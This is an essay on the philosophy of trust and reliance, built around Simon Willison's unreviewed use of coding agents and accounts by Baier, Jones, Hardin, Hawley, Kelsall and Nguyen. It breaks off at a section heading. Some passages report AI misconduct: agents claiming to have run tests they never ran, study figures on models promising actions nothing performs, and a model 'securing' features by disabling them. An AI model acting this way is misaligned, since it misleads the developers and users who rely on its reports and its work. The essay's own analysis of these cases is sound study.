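# Trust and reliance: machine output, other people's code and results nobody has checked

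## Relying on a result that has not been checked

Trust and reliance both involve depending on something, and philosophers disagree about whether they are the same. Most of what a person acts on in a day comes from someone or something else, such as a colleague's figures, a map, a search result or a program, and nobody has time to check all of it. Philosophers have studied this dependence mostly between people, both in ethics and in work on testimony, in which one person tells another something and offers their word as a reason to believe it. Machines now produce many of the results people depend on, including a large share of new software, and it is unclear how much of this philosophical work applies to machines.

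### A programmer who stopped reading all the code

Simon Willison has been a software engineer for 25 years and co-created Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. On 6 May 2026 he published *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, after a podcast conversation with the investor Joe Ruscio led him to a realisation he called disturbing. Willison works with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and change code over many steps with little supervision. Before that conversation, he had kept two ways of using them firmly apart. In "vibe coding", a person asks for a program, never looks at the code, and judges only whether it seems to work. In "agentic engineering", a professional uses the same tools but applies knowledge of security, maintenance and performance. He thought vibe coding was fine for a personal tool whose bugs hurt only its owner, but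 "grossly irresponsible" for software that handles other people's information.

He no longer read all of the code in his professional work either. His example is a JSON API endpoint, a small component that runs a database query and returns the answer in a standard format for other programs to use. In his experience, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets this right and adds automated tests and documentation when he asks, so he does not read the result. He says he feels guilty about this, and asks whether it is responsible to put code he has not reviewed into production, where real users depend on it.

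Willison found it helpful to remember his time as a manager at larger companies, when another team would hand over, say, a service for resizing images. He did not read every line of its code. He read the documentation, resized some images and got on with his own features, and he would look at the code only if bugs appeared or the service ran badly. He was starting to treat coding agents the same way, but the comparison still made him uncomfortable because people are accountable for what they do. A team can build a reputation, which gives it a reason not to hand over rubbish. Claude Code has no professional reputation and cannot take accountability for its work. It has done many straightforward jobs properly, though, and Willison worries that each unmonitored success makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

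In Heavybit's *Ep. #9, The AI Coding Paradigm Shift with Simon Willison*, Willison says he still reviews anything "security adjacent", and that it takes years of practice to know what counts. He had built up trust in Claude 4.6, but 4.7 had just come out, and he did not know how long it would take before he trusted it not to make odd mistakes.

Willison's view changed gradually. In October 2025 he suspected that a key skill in working with agents was an intuition for when close review is unnecessary, and found the thought "deeply uncomfortable" (Willison, 2025). *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* (2026), his write-up of a February 2026 conference talk, is the first of these writings to make the comparison with other teams. In the talk he named Claude Opus 4.5 as the first model he had come to trust, for classes of problem he had seen it handle before. He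 also described the security company StrongDM, whose engineers neither write nor read code, and called the practice "wildly irresponsible". By 22 August he sounded more settled, and maintained that reviewing every line had never been the most effective way to validate a change (Willison, 2026).

Other experienced programmers have moved in the same direction. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) takes back advice from two years earlier to review every line of generated code. Osmani still thinks every change needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it, but the review need not be a careful human reading. Osmani helps build a coding tool and acknowledges not being neutral.

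### What it means to rely on something

Willison relies on the endpoint. Philosophers give "rely" a fairly exact sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes from Richard Holton. Holton wrote in 1994 that to rely on something happening, a person needs only to plan on it, to "work around the supposition that it will" happen. Reliance is therefore acting on the supposition that something will work or is true, with or without believing it. Willison relies on the endpoint because he builds further features on it as though it returned the right data, whatever he thinks of its quality.

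Reliance differs from belief, because a person can rely on something she doubts. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen describes crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes. The walker inspects the ground before each step and is still unsure of it, but she has to step somewhere, and when she does, she relies on that patch of ground. *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* points out that reliance also responds to practical reasons. If there is no other way across the field, the walker has a good reason to step on the mud but no reason to believe it is firm.

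Hoping for something commits a person to less than relying on it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who lends £100 to a loved one with a terrible record of repaying debts but stays optimistic about getting it back. The encyclopedia uses the case to separate wishing from trust, but it can also show how hoping differs from relying. The lender is relying on the money if she has promised the same £100 to her landlord, but not if she hopes for it and budgets as if it were gone.

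Delegating a decision goes further than relying on a result. In *Trusting Machines*, a blogger who writes as rodney says that a person who relies on a machine's output still acts on it themselves, whereas a person who delegates gives the machine authority to act or decide within some scope. Willison himself decided that he wanted an endpoint and what it should return. In Spawn, an online game whose development he described in October 2026, an AI agent instead receives each bug report and decides whether it is a real bug to fix, something to leave alone, or an intended feature that needs a decision. A change usually reaches the player within the hour.

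Delegation still involves reliance, since Spawn's owners make plans that assume the agents decide well. But it adds a way to fail. When the company had a different model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, apply the fixes from a security review, the model secured the insecure features by switching them off. The code may have been fine, but the company had left the choice to the model, and the model chose badly.

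### Three ways for a result to be unverified

Nobody had read the code for Willison's endpoint, but automated tests had partly checked it. Checking includes any procedure that could reveal that a result is wrong, so the tests count even though the agent that wrote the code also wrote them. The word "unverified" is also imprecise because people apply it to three situations that leave the person relying on the result with quite different options.

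Sometimes people don't check a result even though they could. Willison has the skill to read the code for a JSON endpoint and has it in front of him, but he skips it to save time and can still read it later. He could also open the image-resizing service's code when something went wrong. People can also leave something unchecked without deciding to. Ruscio told Willison that he had been adding features to a side project for two or three weeks before it occurred to him that he had never looked at the code.

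In other cases the person lacks the skill or the access to check the result. If the software Willison's non-programmer asked for does not work, the only option is to tell the agent and "cross your fingers". Such a user can see that a page loads but not whether it stores passwords safely. A company that buys a closed commercial program cannot read its source code, however skilled its engineers are. People in this position have to rely on evidence from others. Willison remarks that a large company choosing software to manage its customer records would want at least two other giant enterprises to have used it successfully for six months.

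Finally, there are results that no human could check as a whole. In October 2026 Willison typed a one-sentence request into his phone for an extension that would let SQLite, a common database, answer queries in the SPARQL language. Claude Code worked on this for more than 12 hours and appeared to produce a full implementation. Willison judged that it was "not remotely feasible" to review the code, and he was not sure what to do with it.

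Willison writes that he "can't (or won't)" invest the time to understand what the program can do. Being unable to understand it is different from choosing not to, and a team with a year to spare might understand it. The limit is easier to see across a whole organisation. According to Osmani, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. An engineer can still read any single change but not all of them, and so must choose which ones deserve attention.

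### The parts of an act of reliance

Reliance has the same elements in all of these situations. Someone acts on a supposition, with some evidence about the source. If the supposition is wrong, somebody could bear a loss, and the chance of noticing the error later varies.

An assumption about an unchecked result is worth stating exactly, because people easily act on a broader one than they have grounds for. For example, long experience of an agent writing endpoints that return the right records does not establish that a new endpoint will never return them to the wrong person. Willison's rule about security-adjacent code reflects this distinction.

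Someone who relies on an unchecked result judges its source mainly by its known successes and failures on earlier tasks. Willison said in a February talk that developers can start to trust the models because they can predict what the models will do. Such evidence is specific to the kind of task and the version of the model, which is why the arrival of Claude 4.7 unsettled him. A hundred recorded changes, a good introductory page and thorough tests used to show that the author of a public project had taken care. They are now much weaker evidence, because Willison can produce all of them in half an hour and cannot tell by looking, even with his own projects, whether the result is as good as one made carefully. He would rather know that somebody has used the program every day for two weeks.

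The person who decides not to check a result is often not the one harmed if it is wrong. Philosophers usually describe someone who trusts as accepting a risk to himself, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this acceptance a condition of trust. That description fits a personal tool, where the person who doesn't read the code is also the one affected by its bugs. But when Willison doesn't read the code in production software, the bugs affect his users, who never accepted the risk or knew there was a choice. On this reading, his guilt makes sense and has little to do with the odds of a bug, which he thinks are low for an endpoint of this kind.

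An error is much more likely to be noticed later in some software than in other software that looks equally routine. If an image resizer distorts pictures, somebody will see it. If an endpoint leaves out one record in ten thousand, it may run for months before anyone complains, and a security hole can go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Spawn can reverse a broken change in 30 seconds, which makes many errors easy to fix, but only if someone notices them. Osmani expects the time and money needed to check work nobody read, and to undo failures the checks miss, to determine how fast an industry stops reading its code. Willison has trouble imagining Spawn's methods in software where more is at stake than in a game.

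### Trust, and the task it is for

Willison speaks of trust as often as of reliance, but he trusts Claude Opus 4.5 only for particular tasks. He trusts it to build a JSON interface to a database, but not to handle security unless someone reads the code. Most philosophers treat this as the normal form of trust, a relation with three parts that Russell Hardin wrote as "A trusts B to do X". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants while you are away, but not to look after your daughter. Paul Faulkner takes a simpler form, "A trusts B", to be the basic one, arguing that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of what she is to do. For results that nobody has checked, the three-part form is the useful one, since we have to specify what the source is supposed to have got right.

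In everyday speech, "trust" and "rely" are close to interchangeable. Within a few minutes of the podcast, Willison says that he would trust a team with a good name to protect and wonders when he will start to trust a new model, and both uses sound natural. Someone who trusts a colleague to finish a job normally also relies on its being finished, and both words fit as long as all goes well. Some philosophers distinguish the two by what happens when things go wrong, holding that trust can be betrayed but mere reliance can only be disappointed. In this usage, mere reliance is reliance whose failure leaves a person with no one to reproach. Other philosophers use "trust" for both. Faulkner, for instance, counts reliance together with a belief that the thing will happen as one genuine variety of trust, which he calls predictive trust.

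Four views of what "trust" means bear on Willison's unease. The person-only view is that people can trust only other people or groups, because only these have motives or commitments. C. Thi Nguyen maintains that one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude, a settled disposition not to ask whether something will do its job, and that a person can take this attitude towards a rope as well as a friend. The maker view, which Sanford Goldberg defends, is that trust in an artefact is really trust in the people who made it or stand behind it. The performance view is that trust is an expectation, justified by evidence, that something will perform well.

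## The view that only people can be trusted

Willison was uneasy about treating Claude Code like another team because it has no reputation to lose. Philosophers who believe only people can be trusted think his unease was justified. They say trust is reliance plus something machines lack, but they disagree about what that is.

### Baier's argument

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust among moral philosophers and proposed that trust is reliance on other people's good will towards us. A person who depends on someone's habits or fears, or on motives that have nothing to do with her, is relying without trusting. One of Baier's examples is a local shop where someone has poisoned the food. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying there, though anxiously. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," she writes. They may rely on new security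 guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they no longer rely on other people's good will. Reliance and trust often mix. A customer can rely on the shopkeeper's wish for profit and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while the two wishes do not conflict.

Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours told the time by his walks. If Kant had slept in one day, Baier says, the neighbours might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. She contrasts this with trust, writing that "the trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed."

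Kant was a person, and his neighbours could have trusted him with a secret or a spare key. In the matter of the time they merely relied on him. So Baier's distinction is between two ways of depending on something, and both are possible with people. The argument about machines is that only one of them is possible with a machine. It can be set out in four steps:

1. To trust someone is to rely on their good will.
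2. A person who relies on someone's good will risks betrayal, or at least being let down. A person who relies on a regularity risks only disappointment.
3. A machine has no good will towards anyone.
4. So nobody who relies on a machine trusts it.

Baier was not writing about machines when she drew the distinction. Karen Jones applied it to them ten years later, when she remarked that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces the view that only people can be trusted partly to that remark.

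The conclusion is slightly too strong. People can be wrong about who wishes them well, and someone convinced that a chatbot cares about her is relying on good will she believes it has. It seems natural to say that she trusts it and is wrong to. The premises support the weaker claim that trust in a machine is always misplaced, which is enough for most of what philosophers have wanted to do with the argument.

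### Four accounts of what trust adds

Jones at first kept Baier's requirement of goodwill and added that the person who trusts also expects the other to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Jones dropped goodwill because she could not find a satisfactory definition of it. Defining it as friendly feeling was too narrow, and a definition wide enough to include conscientiousness and benevolence made it a "meaningless catchall". She kept the condition of responsiveness, under which a trustworthy person treats the fact that you are counting on her as a reason to do what you are counting on her for. That person may act out of love, duty or conscience, but she has to know that you are relying on her, which Baier did not require.

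Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, has a similar account. I trust you if I show you that I am relying on you and expect this to give you an extra reason to prove reliable. Pettit thinks this can work on people of no special virtue, because most people want others to think well of them, and if they let me down they lose the good opinion I have just shown. This is close to Willison's point about teams and their reputations. Pettit's definition is narrow, and under it a pedestrian who steps on to a crossing relies on drivers to obey the rules but does not trust them.

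Russell Hardin's account of trust does not require warmth. I trust you if I expect you to count my interests among your own because you want our relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants them around to daydream about. He reliably serves most of their interests, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin explicitly excluded machines, writing that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton" (quoted in Hatherley, 2020, *Limits of trust in medical AI*). This held even for one built to discover and serve his interests, although he might come to rely on it heavily.

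For Katherine Hawley, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Their motives for meeting it do not matter. The commitment may be a promise or may simply come with a role. Hawley imagines a partner who relies on her to cook dinner every night. If she stops, he has no reason to feel betrayed, because she never committed to cooking. Her account also explains well why distrust is more than not relying on someone. I may not ask a colleague for help because she is busy, but I distrust her only if I think she has a commitment and will not rely on her to meet it.

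The commitment account has its own counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor who was in the water after his ship had sunk. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. They followed their duty, and he felt betrayed. If he did trust them, he trusted them to break a commitment.

The table lists four things a programmer depends on, including a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. It shows whether a programmer could properly trust each one under these philosophers' accounts. The answers are fairly definite, although the philosophers were not classifying software.

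| What trust requires | A colleague | A company | A compiler | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwill (Baier) | Yes, if she cares how her work affects you | Doubtful, though people in it may wish you well | No | No |
| Responsiveness to being counted on (Jones) | Yes, if she knows you are counting on her | Yes, if its decisions take your reliance into account | No | Only if adjusting its output counts as responding to a reason |
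| Self-interest that includes yours (Hardin) | Yes, if she values working with you | Yes, if it wants to keep you as a customer | No | No, even if its makers designed it to serve you |
| Commitment (Hawley) | Yes, if she took the job on | Yes, through contracts and public promises | No | Disputed |

Programmers probably rely on compilers more confidently than on any colleague, but this isn't trust under any of the four accounts. On this view, therefore, confidence doesn't separate trust from reliance. A person can also trust a colleague while feeling fairly nervous about it.

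### Trust in AI as a category mistake

Hatherley applied the argument to medical AI, such as systems that detect eye disease from images or predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. Two examples separate trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years, confident that she can relieve his pain. Both men rely on someone, but only Brendan trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley considers different accounts of what trust requires beyond reliance, finds that AI lacks it on each one, and compares trusting a diagnostic system to trusting the sun to rise. Such a system has no motives, and therefore no goodwill and no interests that could include the patient's. It cannot have obligations either. If it misses a fatal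 illness, people blame its designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor.

Hatherley worries that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on something they cannot trust instead of someone they could. Hatherley does not discuss Hawley's commitment account, which is the hardest one to settle for a language model. The claim that AI has no motivation fits an image classifier better than a coding agent that works towards a goal for 12 hours. But an agent can work towards a goal without caring about the person who set it, and Baier's argument requires only that it doesn't care.

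Thomas Metzinger, one of 52 members of the expert group behind the European Commission's 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, made the point more bluntly. In extracts printed as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Much of his complaint was political. He argued that an untrustworthy government or corporation with good, robust AI will behave unethically more effectively, and he thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" served to develop markets.

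According to Freiman, critics of the phrase "trustworthy AI" worry that people who call a system trustworthy may come to treat it as responsible for what it does, which would let the institutions that designed and deployed it escape moral and legal scrutiny. Among these critics, Joanna Bryson restricts trust to peers and sees no reason to trust an AI system if people can trace responsibility for it back to humans. Mark Ryan wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Margit Sutrop allows direct trust in an AI that is sufficiently human-like, an exception that matters more now that language models hold conversations. Freiman expects the phrase to survive because so many policies and proposed laws already use it, and thinks that correcting people's usage is probably a waste of effort.

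Defences from 2025 and 2026 keep the distinction between trust and reliance but support it in different ways. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) holds that a robot cannot, strictly speaking, betray anyone, because betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm. This definition is too strict. Kelsall (2024), in *Towards a Non-Reliance Commitment Account of Trust*, quotes Avishai Margalit's view that the insult of betrayal lies in discovering that the betrayer was indifferent and never had you in mind. Defenders of the person-only view can accept Margalit's account, since a machine incapable of concern has not withheld any.

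The same 2025 paper cites Lars Hertzberg, who thinks we trust a person as a whole. In his view, if you keep the final say over the respects in which you trust someone, you don't really trust them. By this standard Willison does not trust Claude Opus 4.5, because he trusts it only for some tasks. But the standard also excludes the three-part trust that most philosophers treat as normal.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) ask in *Healthy distrust in AI systems* what it could mean to feel betrayed by your car. They explain that the usual reason for saying it means nothing is that artefacts do not take part in a moral practice of mutual recognition. When a person lets you down, the failure damages your relationship as well as the task. They add that talking AI systems are blurring this difference in practice. Experiments can test whether people do feel betrayed by machines, but the feeling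 could be common without being justified.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to treating trust as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which relationships make people who they are, and describe trust as a moral relationship that develops over time. An AI system can mediate between people in such a relationship, but calling the system trustworthy moves trust from people to an artefact and can hide who is responsible.

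Other philosophers want to keep the phrase. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* proposes that trust in AI systems and trust between people are distinct notions with a common core. This is a fair answer to the charge of nonsense, because a word can have two senses. But it does not show that anyone can trust a machine in Baier's sense, and Metzinger could accept the proposal and still worry that readers will confuse the two senses.

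### Trust without goodwill, betrayal or reliance

Baier's first premise, that trust relies on goodwill, faces counterexamples. In Onora O'Neill's, a patient trusts a doctor to treat her properly although she knows that he finds her irritating and has little goodwill towards her. We also seem to trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well. One reply is that Baier required very little, "perhaps minimal good will", and that a doctor who would be sorry to harm an irritating patient has enough of it. Another is to drop the goodwill requirement and say that the patient relies on the doctor's professional commitment. Neither reply allows for trust in machines. The irritated doctor is trustworthy because he has taken on obligations and others can call him to account for neglecting them.

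Relying on someone's goodwill also seems insufficient for trust. Richard Holton points out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Zac Cogley answers that people who trust also believe the other person owes them goodwill, and the trickster doesn't believe this. These cases weaken Baier's definition more than they weaken the conclusion about machines. Philosophers have repaired the definition by adding requirements, such as that the other person owes something or recognises that someone is counting on her, and each requirement is harder for machines to meet than for people.

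Linking trust to betrayal causes a different problem, because not every breach of trust is a betrayal. In *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, Rowland Stout notes that most philosophers have ignored Baier's words "or at least let down" and treated every breach as a betrayal. A goalkeeper who trusts a defender to cover the near post may feel let down if the defender fails, but hardly betrayed. A journal editor feels let down when an author misses an agreed deadline, and may feel betrayed if the author sends the finished paper to a rival journal. Stout argues that to trust someone is to make oneself reliant on them within a joint enterprise, and that betrayal is possible only where the enterprise depends on loyalty.

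If Stout is right, the fact that machines cannot betray us does not show that they are not trustworthy, because much ordinary trust carries no risk of betrayal either. Those who think only people can be trusted must maintain that a machine cannot even let us down, which is less obvious. Programmers divide tasks with coding agents and rely on the agent to do its share. Whether this is a joint enterprise depends on the sense in which the agent is supposed to do its share. A footballer is supposed to cover the post because he has a part in a common effort, while a kettle is supposed to boil only in the sense that someone made it for that purpose.

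Kelsall rejects a more basic assumption, that trust is a form of reliance. In one example, Sarah needs a cat sitter and believes that Tom and Anna are equally competent and willing. She asks Tom because he lives on her street. She relies only on Tom, but it would be odd to say that she does not trust Anna. Kelsall also imagines a regulator that has to treat three organisations alike. Because one is untrustworthy, the regulator scrutinises all three closely, although it trusts the other two. A person can also rely on someone without yet trusting them. Sam stays with his wife Susan after she has cheated on him and refrains from checking up on her, but he still doubts her.

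Kelsall concludes from these cases that trust is a belief. I trust you to do something when I believe you would keep a commitment to do it if I relied on you to keep it. Kelsall calls it "trusting reliance" when I actually rely on you to keep the commitment, and this reliance, rather than the belief, exposes me to betrayal.

The main objection comes from Victoria McGeer's work on "therapeutic trust". Parents lend the family car to a teenager who they think may well abuse the favour, hoping that he will become more responsible. McGeer regards this as an especially substantial kind of trust, yet the parents lack the belief that Kelsall says trust requires. Kelsall replies that they are acting as if they trusted him, and cites research on couples after infidelity, in which the injured partners treated their lingering doubts as a sign that they did not fully trust. This is reasonable evidence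 about how people use the word in marriages, though perhaps not elsewhere. Stout would side with McGeer about the parents' behaviour. On Stout's account, a climber who grabs her partner's hand because there is nothing else to hold is trusting him to keep his grip, even if she expects him to drop her. Stout and Kelsall can agree about what happens in such cases and disagree only about which part of it to call trust.

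The disagreement does matter to anyone who checks other people's work, because on Kelsall's account a company can require review of every change and still trust all its programmers, as the regulator trusts two of its three organisations. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a more common position among philosophers, that monitoring excludes trust because nobody can betray a person who is watching. Kelsall's account does not make trust in machines easier to defend, because trust still requires a commitment on that account, and Kelsall finds it absurd to say that a broken-down car has betrayed its driver.

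### An agent that says it ran the tests

Unlike a car, a coding agent makes statements. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and run the tests. The agent edits a file and reports, "I ran the tests and they pass," but it never ran them. The developer relies on the report and accepts a change that breaks the program. If a colleague had knowingly done this, we would say she had lied and let the developer down. It is less clear whether the agent made a commitment it could break.

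One answer is that it did. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this kind of report a "false action claim", a reply that presents an action as done although no tool call performed it. They borrow their definition of commitment from research on software agents, where a debtor owes a creditor some action, under a stated condition and within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. The agent is the debtor and the user is the creditor. They separate false reports from promises because a report concerns the past. But Hawley's account covers reports too. As Kelsall explains it, someone who answers a question about whether there is beer in the fridge implicitly commits herself to answering truthfully. The agent gave this kind of answer, and Hawley does not require any particular motive for keeping a commitment.

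An example from Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller also supports this answer, though Almotahari (2025) quotes it in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* in order to oppose it. When an employee makes an announcement over an airport loudspeaker, the announcement is an assertion. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way when a computer makes it, so why wouldn't it still be an assertion?

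Tang and colleagues show that people often encounter such statements. They gave models 293 requests for things such as reminders, callbacks and remembering a fact for next time. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do after replying, 45.9% of responses from four small open models promised or claimed something that nothing would carry out. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was 4.4%, although it also judged its own replies. None of the requests was about running tests, so the figures are little evidence of how often coding agents misreport them. They do show that a user can easily believe something has been arranged when it has not.

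The other answer is that the agent made no commitment, because it cannot give its word. Almotahari's argument for this starts from how people cooperate in conversation. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the exchange and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives such respect in a joint undertaking ought to return it, or they are taking advantage of the other person. So if language models had this respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe them none, and concludes that they lack discursive respect and cannot assert anything in the way people do when they give their word. We may still learn from them, perhaps as we learn from a reliable clock, which would put the developer in much the same position as Kant's neighbours.

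The weak point is the claim that we owe language models no respect. Someone who already thinks models cooperate with us could accept the rest of the argument and conclude that we do owe them something. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) reaches Almotahari's conclusion more directly, from the claim that chatbots have neither beliefs nor intentions. It also denies that they have the social standing to apologise. On this view, if the developer confronts the agent and it says it is sorry and should have run the tests, it has not apologised either.

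If I promise you something, I owe it to you in particular, so only you can release me. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) describes tests of whether agents follow this rule in simulated workplace chats. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before replying, dropped promises on anyone's direct word, and nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. Stating the rule and keeping a record of each promise's status corrected these errors. The results do not settle whether the agents had commitments, because people also lose track of promises that still bind them, and a calendar program could follow the same rule without having any commitments.

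Comparing the agent with a simpler program helps to decide between the two answers. A script with a bug might print "all tests passed" without running any. The developer would rely on this message just as she relied on the agent's, but nobody would say that the script had broken its word. The agent differs from the script in that it composed its report in reply to her request and could have consulted a record of what it had done. This makes its report much more like a colleague's, but it does not make the agent answerable for it. A colleague can accept blame, repair the damage at her own expense and lose the team's confidence, and she has reason to care about all this beforehand.

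If a commitment is something others can hold you to, the second answer is therefore better, and the agent made no commitment. Hawley's definition is loose enough to allow a weaker sense, in which any statement is subject to a standard of truthfulness just because it was made. The agent did break a commitment in that sense. But the script's message also failed that standard, so the weaker sense does not give the developer anyone to reproach.

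### What "I trust this code" means

Code cannot have goodwill or make a commitment, so on the person-only view nobody can literally trust it. Someone who says "I trust this code" may mean that they trust its author. For example, if a colleague agreed to write a payment module and knows that others will build on it, the speaker trusts her to have taken care, and she has let the speaker down if she did not. Otherwise the speaker is merely relying on the code, however confidently. The same goes for Nguyen's climber, who says that she trusts her rope.

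Relying on a person's work does not always involve trusting that person. A programmer may publish a small library for his own amusement and promise nothing. A company that builds its product on the library, and counts on him to keep fixing it because he always has, is relying on his habits, as Kant's neighbours relied on Kant's daily walks to tell the time. If the programmer loses interest, the company will be disappointed, but he will not have let it down unless he had agreed to maintain the library.

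Willison's endpoint has no human author in the ordinary sense. He can say that he trusts the code, but on this view he only relies on it. A longer run of successes would give him better grounds for relying on it, but wouldn't turn that reliance into trust. His users, however, can trust him. If the endpoint gives their records to a stranger, Willison has let them down, even though he did not write the code.

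## The view that trust means no longer questioning something

Nguyen thinks a climber who says she trusts her rope means that she relies on it and has stopped asking whether it will hold. On the person-only view, she means only that she relies on it confidently. A novice and an experienced climber can hang from identical ropes and depend on them equally for their lives. The novice tests her rope gingerly and keeps telling herself that it will hold, while the experienced climber thinks about her next move. Both rely on their ropes, but on Nguyen's view only the experienced climber trusts hers.

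### Nguyen's definition

Nguyen defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Trusting a source of information means not questioning what it reports on some subject.

Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that X will do P and to deflect doubts about accepting it. Nguyen models this on Richard Holton's account of willpower, in which someone who resolves to give up smoking intends both not to smoke and not to reconsider when tempted. Although Nguyen does not consider trust a kind of resolution, he thinks it serves a similar purpose. People have limited attention, and settling some questions frees them to think about others.

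Deflecting doubts differs from weighing evidence badly, because a person who trusts does not weigh the evidence at all unless something fairly serious comes up. Nguyen gives the example of trusting a friend about film trivia, then finding good reason to think the friend is wrong about the cast of one Ozu film. He can question that claim and still accept the friend's others. He would lose his trust only if any small doubt became enough to make him check. Trust comes in degrees because the disposition to deflect doubts can be stronger or weaker.

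Trusting something takes more than not thinking about it. Nguyen trusts pavements, distrusts icy and swampy ground, and neither trusts nor distrusts most country paths. He may walk along a path for a while without worrying, but he starts to look where he is stepping as soon as it gets bumpy. One uneven slab on a pavement does not make him do this.

### Losing trust without relying any less

Nguyen's best evidence comes from people who lose their trust in something they have to keep relying on. He was driving on a narrow country highway when another driver lost control and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before, and his opinion of their goodwill had not changed, but he could no longer drive without worrying. In the New Statesman's *How much should we trust technology?* (2021), he adds that the crash made him notice he had also been trusting brakes, power steering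 cables and traffic lights.

Betty Berzon, a psychotherapist, was at home during a 6.6-magnitude earthquake and was sure the house would fall into the street below. It stayed up, but she wrote that being betrayed by the ground felt "like the ultimate treachery". She needed weeks to recover, and had to keep relying on the ground in the meantime. Nguyen also quotes a manual that tells trail runners not to trust stiles or wooden bridges. Runners still have to cross them, so the advice is to slow down and find something to hold.

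In all these cases the reliance stays the same while something else changes. A sceptic could say that the change is in the person's estimate of the risk. Nguyen says that he judged other drivers' goodwill as before, but he doesn't say whether he thought a collision more likely. Beginning climbers are better evidence against the sceptic, because many of them know that modern ropes do not break in normal use and still cannot stop worrying. The climbing teacher Arno Ilgner has them jump repeatedly from just above their last anchor point until falling bores them, and then do the same from a little higher up. They had good reasons to trust the rope before they started, but they did not have the attitude of trust until they practised falling.

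Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, agrees with Nguyen that trust is an unquestioning attitude and that people can trust objects, but disputes Nguyen's account of reliance. Coliva treats trusting and relying as the same thing. On this view, someone who has to drive a car she knows is faulty neither trusts nor relies on it. She uses it because she has nothing better, and takes a risk. The disagreement is mostly about the word "rely". In Holton's sense, the driver relies on the car if she plans her day around arriving, however much she doubts that it will get her there. Coliva and Nguyen can agree on everything else about her.

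### How an object can betray someone

Nguyen accepts Baier's betrayal test, so he has to explain how a rope or the ground could betray anyone. He starts with people's own bodies and minds, since we speak of being betrayed by shaking hands or a failing memory. A person makes her memory part of how she thinks and acts, so its failure can count as a betrayal even though a memory makes no commitments and has no goodwill towards anyone.

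Trust lets things outside us play a similar role. Nguyen and his spouse keep a shopping list in a shared Google document, and whoever is at the shop buys everything on it. He does not ask who entered an item or whether it was a mistake. His spouse can therefore change his plans directly, much as his own memory can, and Google could do the same if it added or deleted an item.

On this account, we feel betrayed when something we had made part of our own agency fails us. This explains why a collapsing bookshelf is annoying, but it is much worse when a car's steering fails or a phone starts to scroll at random. Farmers rely on the weather, but Nguyen has rarely heard people say that it betrayed them, and he thinks this is because farmers never try to make it part of themselves. Similarly, he may be furious if payroll staff fail to do their jobs, but he considers them too distant to betray him.

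Nguyen calls the reaction a kind of alienation, which is either a type of betrayal or something closely related to it. He does not claim that objects betray us in exactly the way people do, or that they deserve moral blame. Defenders of the person-only view can therefore accept that people feel alienated from a failing phone but deny that this is betrayal. Nguyen says he is much surer that the unquestioning attitude exists than he is of the details of his account.

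Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust beside trust in persons. The two often occur together, as when he takes other drivers to be responsive to his needs and also does not question what they will do. But people can also trust the ground in this unquestioning way without supposing that it is responsive to them. He thinks both are called trust because both extend what a person can do. Karen Jones imagines a world of rational, moral and perfectly predictable people in which nobody ever acts because someone is counting on them. That world would be safe, but nobody could directly enlist another person's help. Trust in persons makes this possible, and the unquestioning attitude makes something similar possible with tools and surroundings.

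### Developers who read the code and developers who have stopped

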